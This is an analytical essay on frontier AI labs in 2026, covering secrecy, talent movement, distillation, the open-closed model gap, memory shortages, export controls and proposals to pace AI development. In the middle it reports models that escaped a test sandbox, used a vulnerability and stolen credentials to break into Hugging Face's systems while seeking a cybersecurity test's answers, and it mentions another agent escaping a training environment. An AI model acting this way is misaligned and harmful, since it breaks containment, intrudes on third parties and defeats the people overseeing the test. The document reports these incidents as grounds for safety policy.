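DeepMind's knowledge has been going to other AI companies with the people who leave. The data company Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies. Nolan reported Zeki's finding that, of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

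The movement is lopsided, though. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two people for every one who left, down from 12 in the spring of 2023. Anthropic hired 22 for every departure and OpenAI 5.7, presumably in 2025, the year Nolan gives for Meta's ratio of three to one. Rivals have plenty of chances to learn what DeepMind knows from people who leave, but relatively few people leave Anthropic. So "the research might as well be published" is a fair description of DeepMind's position but much less convincing for Anthropic, even though Anthropic had one of the strongest models by the end of the year.

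Companies can also slow the spread of ideas through employees who change jobs. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that DeepMind made some departing employees stay out of the industry for up to a year. If all ideas took a year to leak in the four-laboratory example, each laboratory would be 18 ideas behind instead of nine.

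DeepMind's secrecy may have driven some people out, which would partly defeat its purpose. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that hiring and retention got worse around the time the publication rules became stricter, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules had made the laboratory less attractive to people who care about research. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

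Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all from Google, to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and Alphabet is a founding investor, as Nolan reported. When the four left Google DeepMind, their knowledge went with them to a company in which Google's owner has a stake, rather than to OpenAI or Anthropic. That knowledge will spread further if Discovery Loop publishes its work or its staff leave.

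None of this helps people who can't hire from the leading laboratories. A university group published the attention technique, but such groups have little chance of recruiting someone like Shazeer. The people Albergotti spoke to work in places that the leaks reach, which may be why secrecy seems harmless to them.

### Chinese papers, open models and distillation

Chinese researchers now publish much of the open work. They lead the world in the number of AI papers and in citations, and they produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. In 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper describing a way to save memory by compressing the record of each conversation, and its competitor Moonshot now uses the technique in Kimi K2.6. American laboratories can read the same paper, so they benefit from Chinese openness without having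 to publish their own research.

Open-weight models spread less knowledge than papers do. A researcher who downloads one can see its architecture, modify the model and study how it behaves, but can't see how the developer chose the data or which experiments failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an analysis of 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the full information about training data required by the standard definition of open source AI.

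Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the reasoning, the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer doesn't need to know how the stronger model became so good.

In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek tested how well a smaller model can learn from a stronger one. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by large-scale reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition for high school students, and the second solved 72.6 percent. Training on R1's answers was also cheaper. DeepSeek added that going beyond the current limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement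 learning.

Distillation therefore lets capabilities spread even when the ideas behind them stay private. A company that distills a rival's model gets a better product but may learn little about how to make the next one. A leading laboratory can also limit distillation by hiding its model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or by keeping its best model for internal use.

### What the gap between open and closed models can show

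Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. If secrecy kept important ideas from spreading, one might expect that gap to grow steadily. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate was three months, and Bogaart and colleagues described the gap as widening slightly since October 2025. Mozilla calculated a similar lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

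The lag is longer on other tests. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and its *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

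Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, since developers can train for tests they know. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to using a single number for the gap because it doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched.

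The estimated gap between open and closed models also depends on how it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looks up when a closed model first reached the same score as each new open one. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. That figure measures the lag behind an older closed model. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long open developers would take to match it.

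These gaps fit the table's row in which everything leaks after six months better than the row in which half never leaks. Outsiders usually seem to have what they need to reach a given level within four to eight months. They may have distilled a closed model or found the same idea themselves, rather than relying on leaks. They also know from the start that the level is reachable, so they don't have to wonder whether to give up.

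The gap also can't show whether the leading laboratories have slowed down. If secrecy halved the rate at which closed models improve, but open developers still matched each one four months after its release, the measured gap would be four months, the same as without the slowdown. To detect a slowdown, one would have to know how good the best models would be if the leading laboratories still read each other's papers.

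Comparing the leading companies is somewhat more useful, because they can't all be copying a model that is ahead of them. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The actual gap was 22 points, which means voters would prefer the top company's model to the fourth's about 53 percent of the time. All four companies keep their methods private, yet their models scored almost the same, which suggests that the ideas behind those models had spread or that each company had found them separately. Users' votes are a weak test of difficult work, though, and by August the SemiAnalysis analysts thought that Gemini had fallen far behind.

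So far the staff have the stronger argument about catching up, but it remains open whether the leaders would have moved faster together. The staff's argument may also weaken as AI does more of the research. It relies on people taking a laboratory's ideas with them when they leave, but by Anthropic's account Claude already led more than a quarter of its research and development work in August. Employees who leave may know a shrinking share of what the company has found. Even if everything still leaked after six months, the delay would matter more as research sped up. If agents raised each laboratory's output from six ideas a year to 60, each would still be four and a half months behind an open field, but it would be missing 90 ideas instead of nine.

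## Whether a slowdown caused by shortages would make AI safer

A shortage of memory chips gives safety researchers, governments and the public more time, but nobody has to use that time for safety, and the shortage slows the richest laboratories least. In January 2026, Hassabis welcomed a slower pace whatever its cause. Most people at the leading laboratories who have since called for a slowdown want one that companies and governments agree on and can verify. By the end of November, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for such a slowdown.

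### What researchers and governments could do with more time

In Davos, Hassabis said that keeping AI technically safe was a "very tractable problem" if the best minds had time to work on it together, but that it would be much harder if rival projects were racing one another. He was also surprised by how few professional economists were studying what happens after AGI, and did not know whether the right institutions existed to share out the new wealth. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he says a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get this right, and adds that this would require coordination.

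He went further in another session in Davos that week. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined, he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. People would have to arrange such a pause, whereas the delay he discussed with Semafor was happening anyway.

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives the most detailed account of how to use a delay. He thought the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways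 that researchers can examine. Amodei believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

He had in mind an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how the models used an unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, then stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take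 over much of the internet.

If Amodei is right, a delay is more useful the closer models are to dangerous capabilities. The memory shortage happens to have come at a time when he thinks researchers can learn a lot, but it probably hasn't given them much extra time. Even on generous assumptions, two years of scarce memory would leave the world's stock of AI chips only about four months behind, and he was asking for a delay three to six times as long.

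OpenAI wants to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. If half of all alignment work came to depend on AI systems running on scarce chips, a shortage would delay that half along with dangerous capabilities, and only the work people do themselves would benefit from the extra time. Legislation and public debate need few chips, so they would gain more from a shortage than technical research would.

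### Rivalry with China and the proposal to withhold chips

When Amodei said in Davos that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline, Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down. He proposed that chip sales to those adversaries stop. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

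As Minton Beddoes summarized it, the Trump administration argued for selling to Chinese companies so that they would depend on American supply chains. Amodei thought this reasoning suited telecoms equipment but not a technology as significant as AI. He compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea so that Boeing could profit from making the casings.

Export controls deliberately create a shortage. Anthropic credits them, along with American and allied innovation, for the large lead in compute that democracies hold over China. Anthropic benefits from the controls because it competes with Chinese laboratories, but the claim that they restrict Chinese compute is plausible, and there is some evidence that they affect one company. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote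 Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, reports from unnamed sources that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That had not happened yet.

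Doubling the time between major Kimi releases would matter, though less than it sounds. Suppose each release comes out four months behind the best closed model, about the average for open-weight models in 2026. With a release every six months, Moonshot's best model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every year, it is between four and sixteen months behind, or ten on average. The controls would then add three months to the average lag, and more if Moonshot could no longer catch up as far with each release.

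During a memory shortage, controls on China may also speed up American laboratories, because high-bandwidth memory that doesn't go into a chip for a Chinese customer can go into one for OpenAI or Anthropic. The most capable models, which are American, may then arrive slightly sooner. Amodei's argument therefore also depends on American companies using their lead to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still wanted the United States to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. He welcomed a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three bills Amodei supports: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress oversight of chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees with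 Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Slowing American laboratories might also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. This is probably true of distillation, which requires an existing model to learn from. A slowdown would do less to restrain Chinese companies that find their own improvements, as DeepSeek has done.

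### A slowdown that companies and governments choose

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI research.

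The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the request as preparation for coordinating later, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one. Some were more alarmed than the letter's wording suggests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

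In a text published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, state lawmakers called on the laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They did not see this as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. The first limit should depend on whether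 people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

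loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity that a laboratory may not go below until it has met the safety condition.

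Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the loss curve for Anthropic's models, as Pachocki had done for OpenAI's the month before, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Researchers measure loss after the first stage of training, when the model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterward and teaches it, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory that had reached the limit could use its spare chips for this second stage to keep improving its models. It could also leave text resembling the test out of the first stage, so that the model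 scored worse on the test than it should.

A memory shortage has nearly the opposite effect. It restrains reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would leave alone, because reinforcement learning relies more on memory bandwidth than the first stage of training does. This is an accident of how the chips work, and engineers are already finding ways around it, but it suggests that a limit on loss would need a second limit, perhaps on the compute used for reinforcement learning.

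Amodei's plan relies less on one number. The first step is for independent evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes do, so that they can check the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and he expects some of it to need government help because of legal obstacles. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. His November essay adds an outline for legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

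A company in the lead may want rules that keep it there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether pacing protects the leader depends on the rule. A limit on how fast companies may improve keeps the leader ahead, while a cap on the level they may reach makes the leader stop first and lets the others catch up. OpenAI proposed a cap, and by Karpf's account it was behind. Both companies may be sincere, but each stands to gain from certain details, which is a good reason to let somebody else settle them.

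Some laboratories have also delayed work voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says this had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

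A fixed delay lengthens a short development cycle proportionally more than a long one. Fourteen days add about 8 percent to a six-month cycle but 19 percent to a 2.4-month cycle. These delays are short, and the companies that chose them can also end them. Still, they show that a leading laboratory can slow down a little without an agreement, which Amodei's answer in Davos had made sound almost impossible.

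### How a shortage compares with an agreed limit

| | Memory shortage | Agreed capability limits, as OpenAI proposes | US chip controls on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is slowed | Mostly buyers who can't pay high prices or did not reserve early | Each participating laboratory that reaches the limit | Chinese companies |
| When it ends | When supply catches up with demand | In steps, as laboratories show that they have adequate safeguards | When the US government lifts the controls or China makes enough good chips |
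| What laboratories must show first | Nothing | That their safeguards are good enough for the next level | Nothing |
| Who enforces it | Nobody has to | Not yet decided | The US government |

The last row is the best argument for the shortage. A shortage works without anyone having to trust a rival, inspect a data center or pass a law, and it limits even companies that would never sign an agreement. An agreed limit has to overcome the obstacles that have so far stopped governments from making one. Axios points to a financial obstacle as well, because roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

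But a shortage affects careful and careless laboratories alike. A laboratory that spends its spare chips on testing falls behind one that spends them on training, just as it would if chips were plentiful, and scarcity may strengthen the temptation to put training first because each chip is worth more. OpenAI has said that safety should come first if certain safety standards can't be met without slowing the growth of capabilities. A shortage slows that growth whether or not laboratories have met any standards, and when it ends, they can speed up again without having met any.

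### The overhang objection

Hassabis had once argued against a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Hassabis did not. He told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book about Hassabis and DeepMind, that only those who signed would have stopped and that nobody would have monitored them.

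He also thought that a pause could make things worse. Chips and data centers would continue to improve during a ten-year moratorium, creating a store of unused capacity called an overhang. When the moratorium ended, a talented programmer in a garage might have "a home computer with the power of a data center". AI safety would then depend on whoever happened to have a computer, rather than on the few leading actors of 2023, who all knew each other.

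If no laboratory trains a new model for two years while hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, the world will have 6.25 times as much compute when the pause ends (2.5 × 2.5). If researchers also improved algorithms enough to triple what the same compute can do each year, the first models after the pause could use the equivalent of 56 times the old compute (6.25 × 9). Both figures are probably too high for a real pause, because companies would buy fewer chips if they had no new models to train, and it is hard to improve training methods without large experiments.

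The table compares four paths, assuming that laboratories use a constant share of the available compute for their largest training run. Run sizes are relative to the largest run at the start, which is set to 1. In the last row, a shortage limits growth to 1.5-fold a year for two years, then new factories allow a fourfold increase in one year before growth returns to 2.5-fold a year.

| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
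|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 | 39 |
| Two-year pause, then no limit | 1 | 6.25 | 15.6 | 39 |
| Two-year pause, then a limit that rises 2.5-fold every six months | 1 | 1 | 6.25 | 39 |
| Two-year shortage, then a year of catching up | 1.5 | 2.25 | 9 | 22.5 |

A pause never puts laboratories ahead of where they would have been without one, and after two years they reach the same 6.25. They lose the model in between, which researchers could have studied for warning signs before anyone built the larger one. In exchange, they get two years to study the old models. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much researchers can learn from the old models. Amodei's bacteria comparison implies that it would have been a bad trade in 2023 and a much better one in 2026.

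A limit that rises in steps removes most of the problem. In the third row, the limit rises 2.5-fold four times after the pause, and laboratories catch up with the hardware two years after the pause ends. But somebody has to enforce the limit during those two years, when laboratories are most tempted to use the idle chips.

Hassabis's answer in Davos is hard to reconcile with his objection to the letter. A pause that everyone joined would address his complaint that only the signatories would stop, but chips would still improve during it unless the agreement also covered hardware. His answer was too short to show whether he had changed his mind as AGI came closer or was thinking of a pause with better rules than the letter's.

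The objection is much weaker against a memory shortage, which limits the supply of hardware. Laboratories can't stockpile chips that nobody has made. In the last row of the table, they are still behind after four years and have gone through every model size along the way.

A jump is still possible when the shortage ends. In the example, compute grows fourfold in the third year, faster than it ever does without a slowdown. While laboratories wait for memory, they can build up money, electricity, finished buildings and ideas that nobody has had the chips to test. They will also have learned to use memory more efficiently. If engineers halve the memory each user needs and the supply then doubles, laboratories can serve four times as many users or run four times as many agents.

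The shortage could also end at a bad time. Most forecasts put its end between late 2027 and 2030, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If both are right, new factories will start to deliver large amounts of memory just after AI systems have learned to do AI research, and those systems could use the new chips at once. A limit tied to safety would be tightest at that point, whereas the shortage would be easing. The shortage could instead end because demand for AI falls, as falling demand has often ended memory booms before. In that case there would be little reason to fear a jump.

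### Concentration and outside safety research

High prices favor companies that can sign contracts years ahead, so a long shortage concentrates compute in a few rich firms. OpenAI itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If a few companies had most of the world's compute, they could shape how society uses AI, whatever their intentions, and nobody else would have the means to build an alternative.

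However, concentration helps anyone who wants an agreed slowdown, because it is easier to negotiate with five companies and inspect their data centers than to do the same with fifty. This was part of Hassabis's reason for opposing the 2023 letter. A shortage might therefore help bring about an agreement even if it does little for safety directly. The advantage disappears if the companies spend the years of concentration only racing each other.

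Independent safety researchers are among those hurt by shortages, because they need chips to study the internals of open-weight models, to retrain models and see whether a safety method still works, and to replicate companies' reported findings. When the price of renting a GPU rises by 30 percent, a fixed grant buys 23 percent fewer hours. A university group needs at least two of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, and several more to retrain it. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, so after one year a group with a flat budget would be spending a quarter as much relative to Anthropic as before.

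Some safety research needs little hardware. Many researchers test models through a company's ordinary paid service, or work with small ones. But small models can't reproduce the behavior that worried Amodei, which came from groups of highly capable agents. Laboratories could give outside groups free computing time, and a government that wanted to make good use of the shortage could buy chips for them. Embedded evaluators don't need their own hardware because they work on the company's systems, but they depend on the company for access.

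### What secrecy hides

Secrecy also affects safety, because it can keep both safety techniques and failures hidden from the rest of the industry. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once they are published, and this is one of his main reasons for running a leading laboratory. If a company finds a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users and keeps the method private, its rivals go on releasing models without it. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed people across the industry because OpenAI disclosed it, and the employees' statement followed a week later.

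On the other hand, a published method for making models more capable helps every developer, including careless ones. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the redactions to the METR assessment. The company also had an obvious commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material was dangerous.

The METR assessment shows why it is difficult for a laboratory to publish its safety findings while keeping its training methods private. To judge how much AI is speeding up research, the public would need to know what the AI is doing, and a good description of that would help a rival do the same. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

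METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say which important evidence was missing. An evaluator that can see private data and report a verdict allows some checking without full publication, provided that people trust the evaluator and the company can't block the verdict. The arrangement did not fully meet the second condition because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, although it did not redact the main conclusions.

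Agreements to slow AI development require laboratories to share at least the kind of loss curves that Pachocki and Kaplan have now published. Before November, laboratories rarely shared these curves, and without them nobody could tell which company had reached a limit. The secrecy that Hassabis regretted in January may slow the spread of dangerous methods by a few months, but it also makes it harder to agree on the slower pace he wanted.
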